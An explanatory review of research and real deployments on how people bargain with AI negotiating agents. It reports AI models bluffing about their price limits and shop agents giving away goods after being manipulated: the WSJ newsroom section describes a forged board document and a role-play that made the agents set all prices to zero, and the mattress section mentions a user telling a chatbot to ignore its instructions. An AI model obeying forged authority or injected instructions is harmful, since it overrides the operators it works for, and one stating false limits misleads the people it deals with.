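In the Osaka experiment's beneficiary condition, each participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid according to their own points. Otherwise, their pay depended on what an AI had earned in the same role against somebody else. Being stingy to the AI could therefore cost another participant money. The instructions did not state this explicitly, but 24 of the 26 participants said afterwards that they knew it.

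People accepted 97.6 percent of the AI's offers below 50 when someone could receive its points, compared with 86.0 percent when nobody could. Having a beneficiary did not significantly raise the offers people made themselves. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first mover's strong position tempted people to keep more, and that this temptation outweighed any concern for the beneficiary.

The payment rule also halved the chance that a person's own points would count, so people had less to lose by being generous or by rejecting an unfair offer out of anger. Yet they were no more generous and rejected fewer offers. Lower personal stakes don't easily explain either result.

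*Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found a similar beneficiary effect in the simpler ultimatum game, which has a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. People were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. But they generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its gains or came with no explanation. This counts against the idea that people always bargain harder with machines.

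People still treat an AI differently from a human when another person receives the money it earns. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for another participant, who kept the money. In the ultimatum game, people offered an average of 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond and 4.81 when the participant would. They also trusted ChatGPT less and cooperated with it less in the other games, and unlike the people in the 2021 experiments, they expected it to be less kind than a human.

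Most of these people made one decision for a human opponent and another for ChatGPT. Putting the two side by side may have exaggerated the difference by drawing attention to it. When people made a single decision without knowing whether they faced ChatGPT or a human, they were as generous as they were towards humans.

Godazgar and colleagues tested the effect of wording by describing the "AI" players either as independent agents or as delegates acting for a human. The gap in earnings was 16.0 pence a round with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, but telling customers that an agent represents a person seems unlikely to make their opening offers much more generous. It may make them more willing to accept the agent's offers.

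### Refusals that cost people money

Dislike of an AI opponent can also hurt the person who feels it. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) let people choose whom to bargain with in an extended ultimatum game with 480 participants. They could choose a human, a human with an AI adviser, or an AI acting alone for a human who had no say. Most of the people receiving offers chose a human, and they demanded more before accepting a deal with the AI acting alone.

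The researchers also paid people for accurate predictions of each opponent's behaviour, so they could identify those who expected to earn most with the independent AI. The overwhelming majority of them avoided it anyway. A customer like that might pay more to deal with a human seller and would never learn how much the AI would concede.

People may be quicker to turn down a bad offer when it comes from an AI. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) reports that, in a 21-round ultimatum game, people were more likely to reject an offer that favoured the other side if it came from an AI, even though rejecting it meant giving up money. They also felt worse about such offers when an AI made them. But when an offer favoured them, they were less likely to reject it if it came from an AI.

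In the ultimatum game, rejecting a positive offer always costs money in that round. In the Osaka experiment, the second mover could in principle do better by refusing, but not when the offer was 40, because even if the AI had then given her all 100 points, they would have been worth only 40 to her. Yet people refused 18 of the AI's 130 opening offers in the plain AI condition, almost all of which were 40. Second movers averaged 36.7 points but would have earned about 40 by accepting every time.

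People refused low offers from humans about as often, so these costly refusals were not specific to the AI. People in Osaka also reported less anger at the AI than at human opponents, the opposite of what Borthakur and colleagues found. Perhaps an offer of 40 out of 100 isn't insulting enough to show how people react to a really bad offer from an AI.

Refusing an offer can be worthwhile in the long run if it teaches the other side to offer more. Dvorak and colleagues raise this possibility because people in their experiment demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a human before accepting (4.17 compared with 4.12). In Osaka, refusing could not teach GPT-5.4 to offer more, because the model started each round afresh. It might work on a company's agent if somebody reviewed the failed negotiations and changed the agent's instructions.

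### Accepting a machine's price

Some people bargain less against an AI. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations between companies, between companies and consumers, and between consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought algorithms were precise and knew the market well. The tendency was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. Shen and Jin describe it as a tactical advantage for retailers.

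People may also take a bad offer less personally when no human made it. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that an AI could partly overcome consumers' resistance to unfavourable treatment, but that it also got less credit than a human for treating them well. An AI seller may therefore meet less resistance than a human when it raises its price, and earn less goodwill when it lowers it.

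The later rounds in Osaka fit this pattern. In the last five, people were significantly more likely to accept an unfair opening offer from the AI than from a human, and they accepted nearly all of the AI's offers. They may have worked out that refusing 40 points was a mistake, or stopped seeing the offer as an insult, rather than given in to the machine's authority. Accepting earned them more in that game, but a customer who accepts a shop's first price because a computer chose it may miss a discount.

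Who makes the first offer seems to matter a lot. People were stingier towards an AI when they proposed the split or decided it alone, as in Osaka and the Trust game. When the AI made the offer, some people rejected it at their own expense, some treated it like a human's offer, and others yielded. A shop's chatbot usually names a price first, so experiments in which people make the first offer may overstate how hard its customers will bargain.

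Whether customers yield also depends on whether they still believe the AI is competent. Shen and Jin found that casting doubt on the AI's infallibility reduced the extra deference among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. A customer who has seen a screenshot of the same chatbot giving something away has a reason to doubt its first price.

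## Outcomes of human negotiations with newer language models

GPT-3.5 had no minimum price when it sold imaginary cars to passers-by at a public event. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 against harder opponents, people finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. They also gave it a clearer task, with private instructions, a price limit and a fixed number of rounds.

### Selling a property to GPT-5

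In the price-only exercise, called Main Street, a student plays the seller of a small multi-unit property and GPT-5 plays the buyer. The seller wants to simplify her holdings but can keep the property if the talks fail. The buyer wants the property because it completes a larger site, but has a strict maximum price and could pursue another site. They exchange written messages for up to six rounds. To close, one side submits the final terms in a fixed format and the other confirms them. If they have not confirmed a deal after six rounds, both sides fall back on their alternatives.

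The students did the exercise during the last lecture. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two versions of GPT-5 and randomised who spoke first. The base version used only its instructions and the conversation, while the scaffolded version also wrote private notes and a plan before each message. The main analysis used a random sample of 68 of the 82 completed deals, with 17 for each combination of version and first speaker.

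| Version of GPT-5 | Deals | Student's average gain | GPT-5's average gain | Student's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34 | $83,721 | $116,279 | 41.9% |
| Scaffolded | 34 | $75,176 | $124,824 | 37.6% |

The gains in each row add up to $200,000, the width of the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). The average student got about $16,000 less than an even split against the base version and $25,000 less against the scaffolded one.

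To check that this wasn't luck, Zhu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the deals by the size of the gap between the two sides' gains, then adds up the ranks of the deals each side won. If the sides were evenly matched, the two sums would be about equal. GPT-5 had about 74 percent of the total in its base version and 91 percent with scaffolding. Chance is unlikely to explain either result (p = 0.019 and p < 0.0001, respectively).

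### How many students beat it

The students' results varied considerably. Their shares of the surplus averaged 39.7 percent, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many students took more than half, but if the shares followed a bell curve, about 29 percent of the students, or 20 of the 68, did better than GPT-5.

The rank sums also limit how many students could have beaten the model. Against the scaffolded version, the deals that students won accounted for just under 9 percent of the total, or about 52 of 595 rank points. Even if these deals had the smallest margins, and therefore ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, nine of them would add up to 45 points and ten to 55. So at most nine of the 34 students beat the scaffolded version. The same calculation gives a limit of 17 of 34 for the base version.

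A minority of trained people therefore got the better of GPT-5, but that doesn't show that they were good at exploiting it. Each student negotiated the property sale once, and some would have finished above half by luck even if all of them had been equally skilled. A second sale by the same students would have shown whether the winners could do it again. The paper doesn't analyse the students' tactics either, so it is unclear whether the winners opened higher, conceded later or happened to negotiate when GPT-5 conceded more.

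### Private notes and plans

Before each message, the scaffolded version writes two notes that the student doesn't see. The first records both sides' offers, the best complete offer the student has made, and where she has moved or held firm. In the same note, the model estimates how much she cares about each issue, and the prompt instructs it to label guesses as guesses. The second note is a plan for the next message, with a goal, some tactics and a draft offer. Under the rules for this note, the model should use anchors in the early rounds, try something else if the last message didn't move the other side, and accept once an offer meets its criteria.

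One of these rules covers retreats from an earlier offer, which GPT-3.5 handled badly. When a car buyer lowered his bid from 20,000 to 15,000 dollars, GPT-3.5 praised the step and cut its price again. If a student asks GPT-5 for 680,000 dollars and then goes back up to 690,000, the notes still list 680,000 as her best offer, and the rules require the model to resist the increase by citing that offer.

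The notes also included instructions for the scaffolded version to predict the student's next move by studying their concession pattern, while nobody had taught the student to study GPT-5's.

It is unclear how much the scaffolding helped. GPT-5's share was 4.3 points higher with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With 34 deals in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a difference of at least about 12 points, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of 4 points. More importantly, GPT-5 beat the students even when it had no scaffolding.

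Zhu and colleagues also tested the parts of the scaffolding separately, with 12 models negotiating a job offer in self-play. The notes alone significantly raised the joint gain for three models, and the notes and plan together did so for six. GPT-5 had little room to improve, going from 96 to 97 percent of the largest possible gain. These figures measure how well two copies of a model find trades that help both, so they are weak evidence of how hard the model bargains over price.

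### A job offer with seven issues

Students did better in Hire Talent, in which a company recruiter and a candidate for a senior marketing job negotiate seven issues:

- the start date
- the office location
- the base salary
- the remote-work policy
- the signing bonus
- the amount of vacation
- a special rotation, which is possible only with one of the start dates

Each side scores the final contract with a private point system. The recruiter wants an early start and a particular office. The candidate wants a late start and cares a lot about salary and the signing bonus. A recruiter who only haggles over salary will miss trades, such as conceding an issue that is worth few points to her and many to the candidate.

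Just before this assignment, the students had a lesson on how to approach this kind of negotiation. They then did the exercise on their own time, always against the scaffolded version. Of 55 sessions, 51 ended in a deal. The main analysis uses 40 of those deals, balanced by the student's role and by who spoke first.

The students took 53.8 percent of the surplus on average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44.5 to 62.9 percent, so the data are consistent with anything from a small advantage for GPT-5 to a large one for the students. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides are equally good as they are if one is systematically better, which is only moderate evidence that they are equally good.

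A sample of 40 could easily have missed an advantage that a company would care about. The students' true average would have had to be around 64 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. The paper's abstract describes GPT-5 as matching or outperforming trained students, but in this exercise the students were nominally ahead. An appendix makes only the weaker claim that there is no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

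Individual results varied much more than in the property sale. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 30 points, compared with 18. If the results followed a bell curve, about one student in six would be above 83 percent and another one in six below 24 percent. With several issues to negotiate, some deals strongly favoured the student and others strongly favoured GPT-5.

The better result can't be credited to the lesson, because too much else changed between the two exercises. Students played both roles in Hire Talent and only the seller in Main Street. They worked in their own time, which gave them more opportunity to think or to ask another chatbot for advice. The number of issues also changed, and GPT-5 may be better at haggling than at trading one issue against another. To measure the effect of the lesson, the researchers would have had to give it to only half of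 the students.

### Skill or a better role

Because no student bought the property from another student, GPT-5's 60.3 percent could reflect its skill, an advantage for whoever plays the buyer, or both.

Roles can matter, and Zhu and colleagues allow for that when they rank the models. But in the house sale run by Heddaya and colleagues, human buyers took about 52 percent from human sellers, so being the buyer gave them very little advantage. The Main Street story doesn't obviously favour the buyer either. GPT-5's character needs that plot to complete a larger site, which should encourage a seller who finds out to hold firm.

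In the study, 23 pairs of people negotiated a different job offer so that the researchers could measure how much of the possible joint gain people achieve. The pairs achieved 87.4 percent on average, but their results don't settle the question.

The closest available evidence comes from negotiations between models. In another price-only exercise, a homeowner and a contractor negotiate over the removal of storm debris, and every model plays both roles equally often against every other model. The base version of GPT-5 took 63.1 percent of the surplus on average, the most of the 13 models. A role advantage can't explain that result, because GPT-5 played each role half the time. GPT-5 is therefore a strong negotiator compared with the other models. Against the same version, the students kept 41.9 percent of the surplus, slightly more than the 36.9 percent that other models kept on average, though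 the comparison is rough because the exercises differ.

The human baseline for Hire Talent can be calculated without an experiment. Students played the two roles equally often in the balanced sample, so human pairs would average exactly 50 percent. The opponent effect in completed deals is therefore 3.8 points in the students' favour. If the four failed talks are counted as zeros, the students' average drops to 49.9 percent. The effect is then about zero if human pairs would always have reached a deal, and between 3 and 4 points if they would have failed as often as the students did with GPT-5. Either way, there is no sign here that people get much more from GPT-5 than from each other.

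The incentives may also have made the students bargain less hard. They included course credit, personal feedback and a lottery with a 200-dollar prize, which students could enter only if they completed a deal, even at a poor price. Someone selling her own building would have had a much stronger reason to refuse a low offer. Zhu and colleagues cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 experiments, which found that the size of financial incentives made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining. But that finding doesn't address the concern that this prize rewarded agreement at any price.

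### Tactics the students never got to try

The students had a semester of negotiation training, but none in how to exploit GPT-5. The lesson before Hire Talent taught them to find trades that help both sides. They weren't taught how GPT-5 usually opens, how fast it raises its bids, or whether it makes another concession when the other side repeats itself. The study therefore measures how well GPT-5 performs against competent negotiators in general, not the effect of any particular tactic.

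The rules also blocked some of the tactics that had worked on GPT-3.5. With only six rounds, sellers had little time to wait for another concession. Each student could make only one deal, so nobody could leave and start again with a different story, as customers of a real shop often can. A student who had lost to GPT-5 might have done better on a second attempt, but the study did not test this.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The researchers could show half of a new class transcripts of GPT-5 buying the property from earlier students, and give the other half the same amount of general coaching. If results varied as much as they did in Main Street, about 51 completed deals in each group, or 102 in all, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. The original exercise produced 82 deals. To find out whether the benefit was specific to GPT-5, the researchers would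 also need sellers with equivalent information about human buyers.

In the Osaka experiment, people divided 100 points with the newer GPT-5.4. They had ten rounds to learn, and they earned only about 2 points more per round than against humans. But they couldn't use words, and nobody taught them a tactic.

### Supply contracts between people and models

Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, studied how generative AI changes negotiations between buyers and suppliers. They note that procurement professionals already use AI negotiators for non-critical purchases. Britt, writing for the procurement company Una, describes what appears to be the same study. In three experiments, people played suppliers renewing a contract, and a customised chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer.

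A contract renewal differs from the sale of a building because the old price is an obvious anchor for both sides, and a supplier who wants next year's contract may not want to push for a high price this year. As in the property sale, though, the person was selling to an AI. An agent that is careful with its principal's money when buying may still be generous when selling, so neither design shows how much of a discount a customer could get from an AI seller.

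### Why results from weaker agents don't carry over

GPT-3.5 gave most of its buyers a good price, and GPT-5 took most of the surplus from trained sellers. Some of that difference is probably due to the model, but the experiments also gave the models very different jobs. GPT-3.5 was told to agree on a fair price and had no reservation price or facts about the car. GPT-5 had a strict limit, a fallback and a deadline. Nobody has shown how much the difference would shrink if the models swapped instructions.

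When the instructions are the same, the choice of model still makes a large difference. These are the average shares that some of the 13 models took from one another without scaffolding, according to Zhu and colleagues:

| Model | One price | Several issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.7% | 58.9% |
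| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.7% | 53.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 36.0% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, but it took a share 12 points lower when haggling over a price. It also closed fewer of those talks, 88 percent compared with GPT-5's 99 percent. A newer model isn't necessarily a tougher negotiator, so GPT-5's successors may not match its success against students.

Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share when there were several issues, but ranked eleventh of 13 when price was the only issue. The students negotiated against GPT-5, the strongest haggler in the group, and did about as well against it as the average model did. In the price-only exercise, the average model took more than half of the surplus against Claude Opus 4.5, so the students might well have come out ahead of it too, though nobody tested this.

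Newer models are also better at concealing their limits than the small OpenAI models that told buyers their lowest price. In one negotiation about storm debris, the homeowner's agent, o4-mini, could pay up to $17,000 but called $9,500 its true maximum. The contractor's agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could accept $7,000 but called $8,875 its "absolute bottom line." Another model, judging honesty, counted about 0.29 false claims per message from the base version of GPT-5 in this exercise. A person who expects an AI to reveal its limit when asked may now get a bluff instead. These figures come from negotiations between models, so GPT-5 may have bluffed at a different rate with the students.

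Some newer agents may also fail by taking too long. The nine models in Liang and Xu's study captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus when delay is not counted, but delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of that surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. A test for agents that give in too quickly would miss this problem.

Some language models still negotiate poorly, however. Before choosing their 13 models, Zhu and colleagues put 232 models through a negotiation in which no deal was possible. The buyer wanted to redevelop a landmark house, and the seller would accept only a buyer who promised to keep it residential. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself six times, and 83 failed to walk away every time. The other 149 went on to a job negotiation, and only 20 of them reached a valid deal that beat both sides' alternatives in all six attempts. A company that picks a cheap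 model from the same catalogue could easily end up with one that failed, and it would then learn very little about its own agent from GPT-5's results.

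## Discounts and losses in real deployments

Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's office in spring 2025. Its customers could bargain as often as they liked and keep whatever they won, unlike the students who faced GPT-5.

### Discount codes and tungsten cubes

Anthropic reports that after some customers won discount codes from the AI shopkeeper, many others used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. The shopkeeper also gave away a bag of chips and the tungsten cube. A human shopkeeper would also hear customers cite other people's discounts, but she might have stopped after the first few codes.

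Some of the losses came from poor pricing rather than haggling. When metal cubes became a craze in the office, the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest fall in value came when it bought a lot of cubes that it would sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic later wrote that mischievous employees had goaded the agent into such sales, but a customer who just asked for a price could have got the same bargain.

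The agent also passed up easy profits when nobody was pressing it. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when the six-pack costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

The model also didn't reliably learn from its losses. After the employee asked about the 25 percent staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it relied on notes. A customer who was refused one week had good reason to ask again the next week.

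### Better tools and a lenient boss

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions told it to research the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, and Anthropic counts this research requirement among the most effective changes. Knowing what an item cost keeps a seller from accidentally selling it at a loss, but the seller may still give in to a plea for a discount.

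Anthropic also added Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive whose name the staff had voted on. It set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and required a margin of at least 50 percent, so an item that cost $10 had to sell for at least $20. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half.

But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price. If the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $20, it would have been losing $400. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes, it would lose $640. Anthropic published only the relative changes, so the total loss could have risen or fallen.

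The chief executive agent denied more than a hundred of the shopkeeper agent's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent of the total. Both agents ran on the same model. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive.

By the end of the phase, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but the improvement can't be attributed to any single change. Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions in overlapping stages, with no clear boundary between the two phases. It also opened shops in New York and London, and a separate agent began selling branded clothing and stress balls, many of them at a decent profit. Staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, so it might have given fewer discounts even with the old software.

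Some staff moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. A product engineer asked the shop to lock in a price for a large amount of onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

### A newsroom tries both versions

Anthropic then let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the setups from both phases. The columnist Joanna Stern described the three-week test in an article that To Vima republished. The older version kept strictly to its rules with a handful of customers, but became less strict once nearly 70 journalists could negotiate with it. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule that forbade it to charge, and all the prices dropped to zero. The business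 was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, the newsroom got the newer version, which had a chief executive agent and for a while rejected requests for lower prices. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story forged a company document and minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made everything free again.

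The newer version apparently resisted ordinary haggling better than it resisted forgery. That fits Anthropic's account of the office shop, where good-faith business improved most. But the journalists had already practiced for a week before they met the newer version, so the newsroom isn't a clean comparison either. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that long conversations had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, and made it lose track of its goals.

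A later Andon Labs agent did refuse a request backed by a fake letter on hotel letterhead when about 25 Fortune journalists tested it before a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But its refusals in that test concerned things like firearms and marijuana, and the 2025 shopkeeper had also refused sensitive orders, so they are weak evidence that the newer agent would hold a price. It also lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. One of Andon's founders told Fortune that he doubts humans could run the vending machine much better, but the article gives no sales figures or human comparison to support this.

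### An offer that the dealer withdrew

In June 2026, news outlets reported an apparently expensive concession by a car dealer's chatbot. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto. The chatbot, "Quinn", which he took for an employee, offered him 27,162.79 Canadian dollars by text message and booked an appointment for that afternoon. An employee then called to withdraw the offer. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, the dealer had meant to pay about 20,000.

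The offer exactly matched what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The dealer's sales manager explained that the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the price to pay. So the overpayment of about 7,000 dollars came from a valuation error. Giacomelli hadn't negotiated for it, and he couldn't have been exploiting the chatbot because he didn't know about it.

The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that he then haggled, asking for 28,000 dollars, and that the chatbot called this reasonable. That would have added 837 dollars, about a tenth of the gap between his price and the dealer's valuation. The dealer relented after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, but it honoured only the first figure, so he gained nothing by haggling.

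A concession brings a gain only if the firm honours it:

expected gain = size of the concession × chance that the firm honours it

Firms are less likely to honour larger concessions because they check large deals more carefully. Suppose a firm honours 90 percent of unauthorised 500-dollar concessions but only 5 percent of those worth 7,000 dollars. On average, the small concession is then worth 450 dollars to the customer and the large one 350, not counting the time spent arguing. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the newsroom, where the AI shopkeeper approved a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, but the journalists sent it back.

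The law may favour customers. In a 2024 case about Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, as it would be for any page of its website. The Autopian concludes that the law favoured Giacomelli. But the Air Canada case concerned false information, not a price that a customer had pressed a chatbot to accept, and the ruling doesn't obviously cover someone who knows the price is a mistake. BMW Toronto has since decided that only human employees will present buy-back offers.

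### Walmart's suppliers and Alibaba's

Systems that bargain with suppliers have a longer record, but most of the results come from their vendors. A founder of Pactum said in Fortune (2021) that a large customer such as Walmart gains 2.8 to 6.8 percent in profitability from each supplier deal. The figure predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence about today's language models.

Such figures also depend on what the agent is compared with. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that about 20 percent of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because human buyers would have cost more than they saved. An agent that wins 3 percent from these suppliers has done better than no negotiation, but a good human negotiator might have won 6 percent.

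Nobody seems to have published a test of whether suppliers learned to exploit the system. How far they could do so depends on how much the agent may decide alone. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart lets its system close deals on frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, within set limits. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement. Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, so in that case repetition helped Maersk.

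Independent evidence with a human baseline comes from a field experiment on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform in China. Ruomeng Cui, Meng Li and Shichen Zhang worked with a company that buys car accessories, and compared the quotes that nearly 4,000 suppliers gave to men, women and a simple chatbot. The abstract of their paper, *AI and Procurement*, describes two conditions, one of which added a message that the buyer was using a smart algorithm to select suppliers. Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence, too* gives the average discounts:

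| Buyer | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18.01% | 22.57% |
| Woman | 19.15% | 18.76% |
| Man | 20.96% | 21.04% |

Without the message, suppliers charged the chatbot more than they charged people. The chatbot only asked for a price, so suppliers didn't have to find a weakness in how it conceded. With the message, its discount rose by 4.6 points, while the discounts for men and women hardly changed. Cui's explanation is that suppliers saw no reason to bargain with a machine that couldn't judge a price. The message also told suppliers that the buyer was comparing offers, but that pressure should have increased the discounts for human buyers as well.

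Herold and colleagues tested AI buyers in three supply-contract experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators. A chatbot told to be competitive got larger discounts and better payment terms than one told to be collaborative, but suppliers trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again.

### Eight pounds off a mattress

Nibble, a British company, sells shops a chatbot that haggles with their customers. In July 2024, a London software engineer named George McGowan told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a mattress for £500. It refused, but he still got the price down from £940 to £870 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *To get a discount from this mattress company*).

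His post about it spread widely. 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount* reports a spike in people using the chatbot, and other users compared the prices they got. One who described his approach as all-out haggling reached £862, which was £8 lower than McGowan's price, a difference of less than one percent. He guessed that the shop had set the limits in advance and that the language model only supplied the conversation.

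That would explain why prices ended up so close together. It also means the discount may not have been a loss. Nibble's founders present the chatbot as an alternative to a blanket discount, so that a shop cuts its price only for people who ask. At Nectar Sleep, another mattress company, shoppers who haggle also give up a bedding bundle. They can either pay a fixed price that includes the bundle or negotiate a price for the mattress alone, according to TechRadar's *I tried to bully an AI chatbot*.

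McGowan expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price. With these guides, every customer could get the lowest price the shop allows, so the discount would no longer be selective. The price couldn't fall below that limit unless somebody also found a way around it. Nibble's co-founder Jamie Ettedgui, who is not a neutral source, said that nobody who tried to trick the chatbot had succeeded.

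### Losses that people don't notice

Project Deal showed that losing a few dollars on every sale is easier to overlook than giving away a PlayStation. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and nobody could step in once their agents began trading. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

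Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honored the deals from only one run. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku model instead of Opus. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents and got better prices. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

The people Haiku represented didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic had shown them the results of all four runs, but not which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

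Telling the agent to be tough had no detectable benefit either. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had set much higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

People didn't bargain in this market, so it can't show what a strategic person would get from Claude. It does suggest that a firm can't rely on reading transcripts or asking whether people were satisfied to spot a bad deal, because a sale at $38 looks reasonable to someone who never sees the one at $65.

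Detecting such losses takes many matched sales. Haiku sold 44 items in one mixed run that Opus sold in the other, and Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average. The published p-value of 0.011 implies that the price differences had a standard deviation of about $9. With that much variation, a firm would need about 650 items, each sold once by each agent, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average loss of $1. An ordinary shop sells each item only once, so it would have to assign customers to agents at random and collect even more sales.

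### Many customers against one agent

A deployed agent faces people who can keep trying until something works. If an attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A plea that works only 2 percent of the time would probably fail in a laboratory session. If 70 journalists try it once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent, and if each tries five times, at least one success is almost certain. One success was enough to benefit everyone in the newsroom, because the agent set all the prices to zero.

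In most shops, other customers would have to repeat the tactic themselves. They can exploit a stable weakness by copying the tactic from a screenshot, but if the first success was luck, 98 percent of their attempts will fail, and few people will post about those failures.

Real customers also invent approaches that no experimenter would think to assign, such as the Soviet vending machine. On Latent Space, the founders of Andon Labs discuss why real humans are "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning unlike anything the agents met in simulation. Operators also learn from these attempts. BMW Toronto changed its procedures after a single bad offer.

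None of these shops had a human shopkeeper facing the same customers for comparison. Anthropic judged that its first agent did worse than a human manager would, which is hard to dispute in the case of the cubes. But a person selling snacks to colleagues might also give away chips, especially if the colleagues were trying to make her do it and the money belonged to a company running an experiment. The testers were there partly for fun, so their success doesn't show how hard ordinary customers would press.

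Failed attempts are mostly missing too. The chief executive's refusals are a rare exception, but they cover only the requests that the shopkeeper passed on, not the unknown number it granted or refused by itself. Anthropic could count the rest from its Slack messages, and the shops that use Nibble presumably have similar records. A success rate for each tactic would be far more useful than more anecdotes.

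## How an agent can be made to hold its price, and what that costs

Anthropic made its shop agent stricter by changing the model, the tools and the instructions at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change helped. Other researchers have worked on one part at a time, either taking pricing away from the model, training it to bargain, or changing only its prompt.

### A formula sets the price

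Freight brokers hire trucking companies, known as carriers, to move other firms' goods, and negotiate thousands of rates a day. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) proposes letting a formula choose every offer and using a language model only to put it into words.

For each load, a pricing system supplies a floor, a target and a ceiling. The broker is the buyer, so its offers rise from the floor towards the target, and it never pays more than the ceiling. The offers follow the same power-law curve as the house seller's prices:

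offer = floor + (target − floor) × t^(1/β)

Here *t* again runs from 0 to 1, and β does the job of *e*, so a larger value means earlier concessions. The system calculates a separate β for each load:

β = 3 / (gap between floor and target, as a percentage of the floor)

A broker with little to gain from haggling therefore concedes early to make sure of a truck, while one with a lot to gain holds out. These are the offers for two loads with a floor of 2,000 dollars and a limit of ten rounds:

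| Target | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,020 | 2,012 | 2,016 | 2,019 | 2,020 |
| 2,120 | 2,005 | 2,030 | 2,077 | 2,120 |

The target can change during the talks. Suppose diesel becomes more expensive after round 2, and the first load's target rises from 2,020 to 2,120. The new curve gives 2,011 for round 3, which is less than the broker has already offered, and carriers take a withdrawn offer as a sign of bad faith. The system therefore skips to the first point on the new curve that is at least as high as the last offer, here 2,019, and continues from there. If the target falls below the broker's last offer, the system repeats that offer.

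The carrier's arguments have no effect on the formula. The broker accepts once the carrier asks for no more than the formula's next offer, and otherwise its offer depends only on the round and the target. A complaint about a missing airbag, which won two discounts from GPT-3.5, would win none here. But a carrier with a good reason for a higher rate, such as a closed road, also gets nothing for it unless somebody changes the target.

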